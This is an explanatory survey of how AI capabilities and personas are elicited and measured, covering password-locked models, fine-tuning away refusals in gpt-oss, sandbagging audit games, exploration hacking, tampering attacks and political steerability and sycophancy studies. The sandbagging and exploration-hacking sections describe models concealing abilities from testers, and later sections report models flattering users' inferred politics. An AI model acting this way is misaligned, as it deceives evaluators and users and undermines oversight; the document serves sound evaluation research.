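The elicitation gap is the difference between the score a tester measured and the score another user could reach with the same model. Suppose a model solves 20% of a set of hacking tasks with a plain prompt, 35% with good tools and 50% after fine-tuning. If the tester used a plain prompt, the gap is 15 points for a criminal group with good tools and 30 points for one that can also fine-tune the model. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a capability claim that leaves out the elicitation method describes only a testing configuration. It cites Apollo Research, an evaluation group, which observed in 2024 that models that fail tasks without tools often succeed at them with better elicitation.

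*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) distinguishes between exhibiting a capability and possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it does the task well on representative inputs, and possesses it if some reasonable prompt would make it do so. A reasonable prompt can't supply the capability, so asking a model to imitate a professional translator is allowed but pasting in a French–English dictionary is not. Showing that a model doesn't possess a capability is hard, because an untried prompt might bring it out. The definition also excludes abilities that only fine-tuning would bring out, so it covers only part of the range of behaviors for a model whose weights anyone can download.

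### What each kind of effort adds

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, reviewed five types of techniques for improving a model after its initial training: tools, prompting methods, scaffolding (software that lets a model work in steps and call tools), selection among several solutions, and generation of new training data. They compared the techniques by estimating how much extra training compute would have improved performance by the same amount. Most techniques improved performance as much as a more than fivefold increase in training compute would have, and some as much as a more than 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

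These estimates come from a review of earlier results. The gains don't simply multiply, because two techniques that correct the same mistakes help little more than one. Developers now build more of these techniques into their models, which leaves less for users to add. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) provide more recent measurements from trying most of these techniques on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025.

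Improving the prompt takes the least effort. Even a detail about the user can affect a model's answers. Greenblatt and colleagues cite a 2022 finding that some models answered worse when users introduced themselves as uneducated. Rewording has a limited effect when a strong model takes an easy test. In *The Wording Effect*, Phi-4 gained less than six points on school mathematics even when a problem counted as solved if any one wording succeeded, and a user who doesn't know which wording will work would gain even less.

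Tools and scaffolding take some engineering. METR's staff first use a small development set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. They then run a separate, larger test set, with six attempts per task, and check that the model had enough tokens to finish. Keeping the two sets apart prevents a scaffold tailored to particular tasks from inflating the score. A tool's value also varies by subject. Access to a web browser accounted for part of gpt-oss's improvement in biology, but in hacking challenges, 74% of the time the model didn't try to browse, and browsing turned up useful information only 4% of the time.

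More attempts and more tokens cost money. Wallace and colleagues had several copies of gpt-oss answer each multiple-choice biology question and took the most common answer, which did not improve the scores. In hacking challenges, they had the model propose several next steps and pick the best one. This improved scores by at most four percentage points.

Removing refusals generally requires access to the weights or the developer's cooperation. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss further training that rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate fell to nearly zero, and it still answered difficult science questions about as well as before. The released model had scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it always refused, so that score did not measure its knowledge. After training to remove refusals and improve its biology, it scored above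 the human expert baseline of about 20%.

*The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025) measures this difference by multiplying the model's willingness to answer dangerous questions by its accuracy on harmless questions from related fields. For example, a model with 60% accuracy that answers 5% of dangerous questions scores 3%. If removing its safeguards makes it answer all of them, it scores 60%. With 80% accuracy, the score would rise from 4% to 80%, so the gap is larger for a more capable model with equal safeguards. The gap widened with model size in both families tested, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The product may overstate the danger if models are less accurate on dangerous questions than on the harmless ones.

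Fine-tuning on the dangerous task itself takes the most resources, because it requires suitable data, computing power and people who know how to train models. Its effect on gpt-oss differed greatly between biology and hacking.

### Success at 1, 10 and 100 attempts

If a model solves a task with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, the same formula as for refusals. But someone who wants a working computer program or laboratory procedure also has to recognize which attempt succeeded. The table shows a task with *p* = 5% for three users who differ only in how many results they can check. The user who can check none picks one at random.

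| Attempts | Can check every result | Can check three results | Can check none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 14% | 5% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 14% | 5% |

For the second user, the number of results they can check soon matters more than the number of attempts the model makes. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success and the user checks three results at random, the chance of finding at least one success is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%, whether the model produced ten results or 100.

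A model's answers are often easy to check in hacking and programming, where a user can run code against tests or try an exploit on a practice computer. In biology, a user may need weeks in a laboratory to find out whether a protocol works, and needs the skill to tell a bad protocol from a badly performed one. Choosing the answer the model gives most often can't replace checking when correct answers are rare, because the most common answer will usually be wrong.

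Even a user who can check every result may not be able to risk many failed attempts. Wallace and colleagues fitted a curve to gpt-oss's results on professional capture-the-flag challenges, which are competition puzzles that require breaking into a practice system. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of them. They think a well-resourced group could make that many attempts in private, for example while searching open-source code for weaknesses. On a live system, hundreds of failed attempts would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed.

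The estimate of 367 also shows that the challenges vary in difficulty. If the model had at least a 1% chance on every one, 138 attempts would be enough to solve 75% of them. A tester therefore can't apply the formula to a model's average score. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had a 50% chance on each task in the mixed third, it would solve half of all the tasks in one attempt and about 67% in ten. Applying the formula to the 50% average would instead give 99.9% for ten attempts.

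But six failures in a row don't prove that a model can't do a task. A model with a 5% chance of success on each attempt will fail six times in a row 74% of the time, and it will almost certainly succeed at least once in 100 attempts. Some of the tasks that GPT-5 seemed unable to do may have been like this. The possibility matters most for tasks whose results a user can easily check.

### Fine-tuning for the worst case

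Filters, account suspensions and rate limits work only while the developer runs the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the refusals, train the model further and prompt it as often as their hardware allows, and the developer can't recall the copies. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) concludes that a risk assessment for open weights should cover the reasonable range of modifications a malicious party could make to the published model.

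Wallace and colleagues wanted to find the upper end of that range for gpt-oss. They imagined an adversary with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They then trained gpt-oss as this adversary might, using the reinforcement-learning software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

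For biology, they trained gpt-oss to use a web browser while it reasoned, on public and internal datasets. Early experiments suggested that the model was furthest behind experts at correcting laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 insert errors into published protocols and trained gpt-oss to find them. Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, but the fine-tuned model remained below the expert baseline on protocols. It beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit knowledge and scored below it on OpenAI's other biology tests. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" capability level, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats.

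For hacking, OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and held back the professional ones for the final test. The model's score on that test rose by less than the margin of error. Without hints, neither the original nor the fine-tuned model completed any of the exercises in simulated networks. The original model had never refused these tasks, so training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses that OpenAI had already tried to train away, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up too early on a promising approach.

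OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that the fine-tuned versions did not reach "High" in either area, and the company released the model. The comparison with other open-weight models supported that decision less directly. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned only their own model, so they probably underestimated the worst case for the others, and gpt-oss may have added even less danger than the scores suggest. But they may also have underestimated the worst case for gpt-oss, because their training data was limited, their scaffolds were simple, and they didn't restore the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. A later user could also apply training methods developed after 2025 to the same weights.

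Later work has begun to standardize this kind of test. *TamperBench* (2026) collects methods of tampering with open-weight models, including direct fine-tuning, fine-tuning on jailbreaks and multilingual attacks, along with proposed defenses. After each attack, it measures both refusals and general ability. Both matter because tampering can damage a model, and a model that agrees to everything is of little use to an attacker if it can no longer answer correctly.

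### Tests in which the answer is known

When fine-tuning fails to produce a dangerous ability, testers usually can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or the fine-tuning was inadequate. Greenblatt and colleagues addressed this by deliberately hiding abilities in models. They trained a model to imitate a strong model when the prompt contained a password and a much weaker one when it didn't. The model's score with the password showed what it could do. They then tried to recover that ability without the password on programming, mathematics, multiple-choice questions, criticism of faulty code, and a small artificial task.

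Fine-tuning on good demonstrations recovered most of the hidden performance. Tasks with long answers often needed only one demonstration, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations from one subject usually recovered performance in other subjects too, even when each subject had a different password. But when the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model that often made mistakes, performance usually stayed well below the true level, however many the researchers used.

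Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognize good answers. In one version, the locked model attempted 640 problems, trained on its best 64 answers and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the ability in programming and code criticism, but did much worse in mathematics, because a model that imitates a very weak mathematician rarely gives a correct answer to reward. If a model's hidden ability exceeds that of any human, nobody can write good demonstrations, so the tester has to use reinforcement learning even though it is less reliable.

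The password may also make the problem easier than a natural one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained small models from scratch with the lock in place, and these took two to four times as much data to unlock as models locked after training. *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also studied elicitation from password-locked models. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) includes a version designed to be harder to unlock, in which training also changes the model's internal representations when the password is absent. Writing the first words of the answer for the model recovered part of the suppressed ability without training. The researchers used this partial recovery to choose which attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, to investigate.

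*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an adversarial test for sandbagging, which means concealing one's true ability. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic formed a red team, which produced five models, and a blue team, which had to find the two sandbaggers among them. Each sandbagger had to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it on at least one test. The other three models did not sandbag but could have distracting habits, such as switching languages.

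With 160 person-hours for prompting, reading transcripts and examining activations, the blue team classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labeled all three honest models as sandbaggers. After another 80 hours, in which it could also train the models, it had classified two correctly. The red team disguised a sandbagger best by training it on the outputs of a real weaker model, so that its mistakes looked natural.

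Fine-tuning was much better at recovering the hidden ability than at identifying which models were sandbagging. Training on one correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The same training sometimes improved honest models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging. This ambiguity matters little to a tester who only wants to know how capable a model is.

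Two kinds of training that take fewer resources did not remove the sandbagging: rewarding compliance, and training on demonstrations from tasks on which the model was not sandbagging. Removing a model's refusals, as in the first stage of OpenAI's test, may therefore fail to reveal a hidden ability. Taylor and colleagues caution that all their sandbaggers came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B, and that models that conceal an ability for reasons of their own may be harder to unlock than password-locked ones.

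Another weakness of reinforcement learning is that the model produces the answers it learns from. If a model recognized the purpose of the training, it could avoid giving good answers, leaving the training nothing to reward. Failing to elicit a capability this way is therefore good evidence of safety only if the model wasn't resisting. *Exploration Hacking* (2026) studies this kind of resistance by simulating the biology part of Wallace and colleagues' test.

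### Modified models as a check on prompting

Developers can use the same techniques to learn about models whose weights they keep secret. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) tests models with various defenses, including unlearning (training meant to remove particular knowledge), against prompt-based attacks and tampering attacks, which change a model's weights or activations. The success of some tampering attacks correlated with the success of held-out prompt attacks. Resistance to the different attacks also varied along only a few dimensions, so the result of one attack helps predict the results of others.

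Fine-tuning helps because nobody can try every prompt. Prompting leaves the weights unchanged, while an attacker who changes them can undo the training that hides an ability. If extensive fine-tuning on good demonstrations fails to produce an ability, a clever prompt is unlikely to produce it.

The inference can fail, as it did in Greenblatt and colleagues' mathematics experiment. Reinforcement learning did not recover most of the ability, although adding the password to the prompt would have recovered it. A tester who treated the fine-tuned score as a ceiling for prompting would have greatly underestimated what the model could do. Fine-tuning can also teach the model something new, which makes the fine-tuned score higher than any prompt could achieve.

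The result is therefore useful to the developer of a closed model mainly when the score is low, because a low score after several different modifications gives some assurance about prompts that nobody has tried. If the score is high, the developer learns what would happen if someone stole the weights, but still needs prompt-based tests to find out whether ordinary users can reach the ability.

### When the tests run out of difficulty

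Even perfect elicitation produces only a lower bound if a model can solve nearly every task in the test. METR has encountered this problem when measuring time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. By May 2026, METR considered measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its existing tasks. Small choices in the analysis had also begun to matter more. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a statistical mistake had lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less.

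*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are still improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR had added tasks that take people far longer than the original ones, and more open-ended work that depends on judgment. Models designed evaluations for METR's researchers, who judged none of them useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

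It is also harder to tell whether the weaker results on judgment show the model's limits. Without a reliable automatic check, a tester can't easily train the model by reinforcement learning or pick its best answer from 100, so the elicitation is weaker. A low score on such a task may therefore be further below what the model can do than the same score in programming. The known-answer experiments offer little guidance here, since Taylor and colleagues, for example, used only tests with clear correct answers.

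### How much elicitation is enough

The measured score is a lower bound on what a model can do, so a developer can add a safety margin and act before the score reaches the danger level. Suppose a developer has decided that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can solve 50% of a set of tasks, and a new model solves 30%. If a month of work on tools and prompts raised earlier models' scores by up to 25 points, the developer could use a margin of 25 points. The new model would then need the safeguards now, because its score plus the margin is 55%.

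METR took a similar approach in an early guide to testing autonomous models. It estimated the effect of its own elicitation work and used the estimate to roughly predict performance after further elicitation. METR measured the effect on new tasks, separate from those it had used to improve its scaffolds, but warned that these tasks may have suited the best GPT-4 agents of the time too closely and so exaggerated the gain. Any improvement raises scores most on tasks at the edge of a model's ability, and may not raise them at all on tasks far beyond it. A margin in percentage points therefore doesn't transfer well from one test or model to another. Past gains also provide little evidence of how much a technique not yet invented would help.

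The main objection to extensive elicitation is that it doesn't reflect what a realistic user could do. Few criminals have millions of dollars of computing power, OpenAI's training software and staff who can assemble specialist datasets. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that some of their biology data probably required more expertise than a novice has, although the "High" level in biology concerns help for novices. Developers who restrict models because of abilities that only their own engineers can bring out may deny many people useful tools without stopping anyone dangerous. The objection is weaker for hacking, where OpenAI expects advanced groups to cause most of the catastrophic harm.

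A novice's own skill doesn't limit what they can get from an open-weight model, because one skilled person can do the fine-tuning and the novice can then download the result. Wallace and colleagues point out that people have already published "uncensored" versions of many open models. With a closed model, the developer can keep monitoring its use and add safeguards as elicitation improves, so a smaller margin is easier to justify unless someone steals the weights.

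Developers can decide how much effort to put into elicitation by considering which attackers they are worried about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates developers on whether they justify their elicitation as comprehensive enough to match what likely attackers would do. It gave 50% on this criterion to a developer that had listed prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools as methods, but had not explained why these were enough or connected them to any particular attacker.

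Testers can also reduce the disagreement by starting with the strongest available elicitation, including fine-tuning on good demonstrations. If the model stays far below the danger level, the developer has little need to settle which users are realistic. If the model rises above that level, the tester should repeat the test with less and less effort, removing first the fine-tuning and then the special tools, until the ability disappears. The least effort that still produces the ability indicates how many people could use it, and whether limits on accounts and attempts would stop them.

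## Testing personas and values

Personality traits and political views have no top score, so a tester has to push the model in both directions. Many studies have instead given a model a questionnaire once and reported its position. They mostly place chat models left of center on economics and liberal on social questions. That position describes the model's answers to one kind of prompt. A company deploying the model can use the system prompt to give it a different outlook, and users reveal their own views as they talk.

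An average over many users can be just as uninformative. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes three systems that would all average 5 on a scale from 0 to 10 for views on abortion. One always declines to take a position, which testers usually score as 5. Another gives everyone the same balanced answer. The third agrees with whoever is asking, so liberals and conservatives get opposite answers, and perhaps no single answer scores 5.

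### The steerability index

*Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models* (Miehling, Desmond and colleagues, 2024) measured how far a prompt can shift a model's persona, the traits and views its answers express. It used 32 dimensions, such as agreeableness and political liberalism, each with a set of statements typical of people at either end.

1. Show the model statements from both ends and ask whether it would say them. The share of answers that point to the upper end is the baseline score.
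2. Put *k* other statements from the upper end into the system prompt as principles the model follows, and ask again. The number *k* is the steering budget.
3. Repeat step 2 with statements from the lower end.

Each score is an estimate, so Miehling and colleagues represent it as a probability distribution. They compare distributions by the Wasserstein distance *W*, which is the average distance that probability has to travel to turn one distribution into the other. Let *B* be the baseline distribution, *S* the distribution after steering upward, and *T* and *L* the distributions if every answer pointed to the top or the bottom. The upward steerability index is

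γ⁺ = [*W*(*B*, *T*) − *W*(*S*, *T*)] / *W*(*T*, *L*).

The downward index uses the distances to *L* in the numerator. If each distribution is a single number and the scale runs from 0 to 1, the index is the distance moved in the intended direction. It is negative if the model moved the wrong way.

Suppose a model has a baseline score of 0.60, and prompts push it up to 0.90 and down to 0.45.

| | Upward | Downward |
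|---|---|---|
| Steerability index | (0.40 − 0.10)/1 = 0.30 | (0.60 − 0.45)/1 = 0.15 |
| Room between baseline and end of scale | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Share of that room used | 75% | 25% |

The two indices average 0.225, as they would for a model that moved 0.225 in each direction. The last row matters because the index divides by the length of the whole scale, so a model with a baseline of 0.95 can't have an upward index above 0.05, however readily it follows the prompt. A low index may therefore mean that the model resisted or that it was already near the end of the scale.

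Miehling and colleagues tested six models from 2024, none with more than 14 billion parameters. With a single steering statement, Llama 3 8B moved 0.22 upward and 0.56 downward on average. Part of this difference must come from where the model started, since an average fall of 0.56 requires an average baseline of at least 0.56, which leaves at most 0.44 for a rise. More advanced models generally moved further and leveled off after fewer statements. Phi-3 medium sometimes moved less when given more statements, and Miehling and colleagues suggest that defenses against jailbreaks made of many examples may be partly responsible.

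Steering, which changes a model's activations directly, also can't raise a trait's score much when the score is already near the top of the scale. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) used steering to measure 53 traits. In one of its two models, steering greatly increased exaggeration and rudeness but hardly changed respectfulness or dependability, which the model already showed by default.

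### Twelve political personas

Miehling and colleagues concluded that many models of the time were hard to steer. Newer models can be steered a long way, at least on political questionnaires. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (Bućan, Sočec and colleagues, 2026) tested seven commercial models in May 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3. Each model answered 70 political items under a neutral system prompt and under 12 personas, and had to choose one of five labels from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". The personas pushed the models toward the economic left, the economic right, social authority or social liberty, at three strengths each. Ten runs of every combination gave 63,700 answers.

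The system prompt explained 88% of the variance in economic scores and 93% of the variance in scores on a scale from tradition to progress. The choice of model explained 2.5% and 0.7%. Differences in how models responded to particular personas explained another 8% and 5%, so the models differed more in these responses than in their average scores.

These shares depend on what the testers varied. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that more extreme personas would have raised the share for the system prompt. They also cite an audit of 26 models that kept the persona fixed and varied the wording of the test. In that audit, the choice of model explained more than 90% of the variance. The 2026 figures therefore show that a strongly worded persona can override the political differences between models, not that all models have the same politics.

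Bućan and colleagues summarize each model by its dispersion, the average distance between its baseline position and its 12 steered positions on a plane where both axes run from 0 to 100. Dispersion ranged from 24 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 33 for Kimi K2, but the uncertainty ranges overlap so much that only rough groups are meaningful. Part of the difference may come from how often a model abstains, because a model that starts out neutral on nearly everything has more room to move when a persona makes it take sides. Without a persona, Qwen3.6 Max chose "neutral" 82% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite 6%.

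Dispersion also combines all the directions into one number. The table separates them for the strongest personas, averaged over the seven models.

| Persona | Distance moved from baseline | Distance still left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Social authority | 49.3 | 17.1 |
| Social liberty | 25.5 | 27.3 |

The models moved further to the economic right than to the left, but they came closer to the left-wing target than to the right-wing one. Bućan and colleagues attribute this to the models' starting positions. Six of the seven models began on the economic left and all seven on the progressive side, so they had further to move to adopt right-wing personas. If an audit reported only the distance moved, readers could mistake the larger rightward shift for a greater willingness to follow right-wing instructions.

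The starting position doesn't fully explain why the models moved further in one direction than the other. On a separate scale for views on government, where 0 is full authority and 100 is full liberty, the average baseline was about 56. The strongest authoritarian persona lowered it by 49.9 points, about 89% of the distance to 0, and the strongest libertarian persona raised it by 29.3 points, about 67% of the distance to 100.

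Stronger persona wording eventually stopped moving answers further left. Five of the seven models gave less left-wing economic answers under the most radical left-wing persona than under the middle one. Safety training that discourages extreme answers may explain this. The questionnaire may also explain it, since a model playing a revolutionary convincingly could disagree with a modest reform and be scored as less left-wing. The models chose "neutral" only 2% of the time under the radical persona, compared with 38% at baseline, so they weren't becoming more neutral.

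A refusal floor is the refusal rate that no persona can push a model below. Bućan and colleagues checked for one only in DeepSeek V3.1, which refused five of 420 items when allowed to refuse any of them. That result is weak evidence about the other six models and no evidence about open conversation. Timoneda also tested Grok 4.3, one of those six, and it declined to take a position in 85% of its answers about abortion. Timoneda counts an answer that describes both sides without choosing as a refusal, whereas Bućan and colleagues' questionnaire offers a "neutral" label for such cases. But requiring a single label also removes most of the ways a chat model normally avoids taking sides.

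### Essays instead of questionnaires

In an indirect test, the model does a task and researchers infer its position from the result. For *POW*, Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025) asked models to write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, a popular online quiz. The models wrote first without a role and then in eight roles, such as an economically left-wing authoritarian. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each essay as agreeing with the proposition, disagreeing, neutral or a refusal. About 90% of the time, it matched human judgments on whether an essay agreed or disagreed.

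The researchers used the resulting positions to outline each model's "Overton window", a term from politics for the range of views considered acceptable to express. The study's abstract mentions 28 models, but its results cover 27. The windows ranged from 0.3% of the political compass for Claude 2.1 to 67.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and fewer than a third of the models covered more than half. Within most families, later models had larger windows even as their default positions moved further to the left. Most models readily wrote essays on the far left and liberal side, but few produced positions that were authoritarian or both economically right-wing and liberal.

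A model can tick "strongly agree" without being able or willing to argue the case, but an essay requires several paragraphs in its favor. Essays are also closer to what people ask chatbots to write, and Azzopardi and Moshfeghi report that indirect tasks produce fewer refusals than direct questions. But the judge can misread an essay, and a model may write a balanced discussion where it would have picked a side on a form. These differences may help explain why authoritarian views were rare in the essays, although the strongest authoritarian persona moved all seven of Bućan and colleagues' models to authoritarian scores on the questionnaire. The two studies also used different models and propositions, so we can't tell from them how much of the gap comes from the format.

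Liu, Diab and Fried (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation*, tested whether the side of an issue a model chose in a multiple-choice survey was also the side they could more easily get it to write statements for. The two matched 51.5% of the time, about the rate expected by chance. A questionnaire may therefore be a poor guide to the views a model will express in its own words.

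### Several traits at once

People often hold views that are unusual for their group. Liu and colleagues found in American survey data that 44.5% of those who identify as liberal or conservative hold at least one of the ten beliefs most strongly associated with the other side. To test language models on such combinations, they paired a group with an opinion, such as a political liberal who wants more military spending. Each of seven models wrote statements from that person's point of view, and GPT-4 judged which side each statement supported.

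The models voiced the assigned opinion 9.7 percentage points less often when it was unusual for the persona's group. For political personas, the average rate fell from 92.5% to 75.9%. Some statements expressed the group's stereotypical view even though the prompt had specified the opposite. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, made models easier to steer but made their statements much more alike. A model can therefore score higher on steerability while expressing a narrower range of the views such people hold.

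Bućan and colleagues found a similar limit in 2026 models. They wrote personas that specified both an economic and a social position, then connected the four corner positions each model reached. The enclosed area covered between 11% and 33% of the plane. All seven models came closer to the left-progressive and right-traditional corners than to the left-traditional and right-progressive ones. This may be partly because some questionnaire items count toward both axes.

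Personality tests show the same loss of range. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) prompted models to express different levels of the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe personality: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness. Each prompt requested one of nine levels of a trait by combining adjectives from a list of 104, such as "silent" and "talkative", with qualifiers such as "a bit" and "extremely". The models then took a 300-item test scored from 1 to 5, so the largest possible shift in a trait's score was 4 points.

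When the prompt set one trait, Flan-PaLM 540B's scores differed by 3.67 points on average between the lowest and highest levels, and Mistral 7B Instruct's by only 0.78. When the prompt set all five traits to extremes at once, it controlled the scores less well in every model. In the small Flan-PaLM 8B, for example, the median agreeableness score ranged from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set one trait, but only from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. A tester who measures traits one at a time can't assume that the model can combine them freely.

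### Answers that depend on who is asking

All of these tests specify which views or traits the model should express. Two 2026 studies changed only the information the model had about the person asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026) gave six models 500 survey questions on which American Democrats and Republicans disagree strongly. When the person asking gave no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats on 70% to 77% of questions. This fell to between 14% and 43% when the person claimed to be a conservative Republican, and rose to between 85% and 93% when the person claimed to be a progressive Democrat.

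Törnberg and Schimmel emphasize that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left, on their measure of the distance between the models' answers and the survey answers. But the models had much less room to move left. Taking the middle of each published range, each introduction shifted the models by between half and two thirds of the available room. On this cruder measure, the models accommodated both kinds of user to a similar degree.

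They also asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. The models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time when the person gave no introduction, 87% when the person was introduced as a progressive, and 19% when introduced as a conservative. When asked to describe the person who gave no introduction, the models nearly always described a researcher, pollster or academic. The standard political test may therefore partly measure how a model answers someone it takes for a researcher. Models' reports about their own reasoning are unreliable, but introducing the person as a university researcher left the answers almost unchanged, as we would expect if the models already assumed a researcher was asking.

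A model could read "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer like a conservative Republican. Törnberg and Schimmel think this accounts for some of the shift but not all of it. Ranges measured with different methods may also not be comparable. DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two models that moved furthest to the right in Törnberg and Schimmel's test, but its window in Azzopardi and Moshfeghi's essays covered only 1.3% of the compass. The two studies may have used different versions of the model, since Azzopardi and Moshfeghi ran open models on their own computers.

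Timoneda avoided the ambiguity by having simulated users reveal their opinions gradually in conversation. In 7,500 conversations with six newer systems, each user chatted for seven turns, asked a question such as whether abortion should be legal, and pressed twice for a direct answer. Two language models scored the replies. The systems behaved very differently on abortion, where 0 means illegal in all cases and 10 means legal in all cases:

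- GPT-5.5 took a position in 93% of its answers. They averaged 8.4 for strongly liberal users and 4.8 for strongly conservative ones.
- Claude Opus 4.8 took a position in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and 3% of its answers to everyone else.
- Grok 4.3 rarely took a position. When it did, its answers averaged 4.1 for strong liberals and 0.1 for strong conservatives.
- Gemma 4 refused to take a position in all 900 answers.

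The result for GPT-5.5 is the most reliable because it answered almost everyone. For Grok and several others, the averages cover only the minority of conversations in which the system took a side. If the answers they refused to give would have gone the other way, the apparent accommodation could disappear.

How much the same systems adapted to the user depended on the topic. All six, including Gemma, adapted to the user's taste when asked whether pineapple belongs on pizza. They can evidently detect and follow a user's opinion, so Timoneda concludes that their restraint on abortion is a policy rather than a missing ability. On climate change and Nazism, five of the six gave every kind of user the same firm answer.

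### Role-play or values

Some people conclude from results like these that language models have no stable values. If a paragraph in the system prompt can turn a progressive model into an authoritarian one, they argue, its progressive answers were only another role. Others reply that playing a role on request is a skill. A novelist can write a convincing fascist, and readers don't take that as evidence of how the novelist votes. On this view, a wide range under persona prompts shows that the model follows instructions and has learned what different people believe, but it is weak evidence of how the model behaves when nobody asks for a role.

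Persona tests can't settle this, because both sides expect a model's answers to change when it is asked to adopt a persona. More useful experiments leave out that request, test what the model does instead of what opinions it states, or examine what changes inside the model.

The studies that vary who is asking don't include a request to play a role. Timoneda's users never asked GPT-5.5 to play a conservative, but its answers on abortion still moved by more than three points. That shift counts against a stable view on abortion, because skill at role-play doesn't explain it. The firm answers on Nazism count in favor of a stable view on that subject. It makes more sense to ask which of a model's positions are stable than whether its values are stable in general.

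*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) tested whether giving a model a persona changes its behavior. Prompting models to be agreeable greatly raised their agreeableness scores on a questionnaire but had almost no effect on a test of flattery, in which they answered a moral dilemma and then saw a user's conflicting opinion. Across 12 models and five tasks, few of the links between questionnaire scores and behavior were statistically significant, and only 52% of those ran in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

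Serapio-García and colleagues had reached a more positive conclusion. They asked models with shaped personalities to write social media posts and had separate software rate the personality in the text. The ratings had an average correlation of 0.67 with the models' questionnaire scores, higher than the 0.38 reported for people. The two results are compatible because the prompt that set the questionnaire score also set the tone of the post, while Han and colleagues tested decisions that the prompt did not mention. Their tasks are therefore better evidence about conduct, although a trait that predicts flattery in people may not predict it in a model.

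Personas may still affect behavior in other ways, and a harmful answer matters to a safety tester even when the model gives it in character. *Psychometric Personality Shaping Modulates Capabilities and Safety in Language Models* (2025) compares models' task performance with and without a personality prompt, and argues for safety evaluations that take personality into account.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical characters such as Darwin, who would have accepted claims now known to be false, for example that light travels through an invisible ether. They then used a truth probe, a simple classifier trained to tell from a model's activations whether a statement is true. If the model had taken on the character's beliefs, the probe should score those false claims as closer to true.

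They compared prompting with several kinds of training. One was ordinary fine-tuning on 300 answers in character. Another, character training, also taught the model to prefer answers that fit a written description of the character and to describe itself as that character. The last was emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behavior makes a model misbehave in many other situations. The table gives the rise in the probe's score, on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. It also shows how often the model defended a false claim when challenged and how often it reasoned from the claim when answering a later question.

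| Training | Rise in truth score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses different claims, including denials of historical atrocities, so it is only roughly comparable with the others. Prompting made the model identify as the character every time it was asked, but like ordinary fine-tuning, it changed the truth scores little. This is the best evidence that a prompted role is mostly performance. It isn't conclusive, because the probe may detect something related to truth, such as how likely a statement is to appear in text. Prompting also had some internal effect, since the character's false beliefs scored as less false on the probe than similar claims the character would have rejected.

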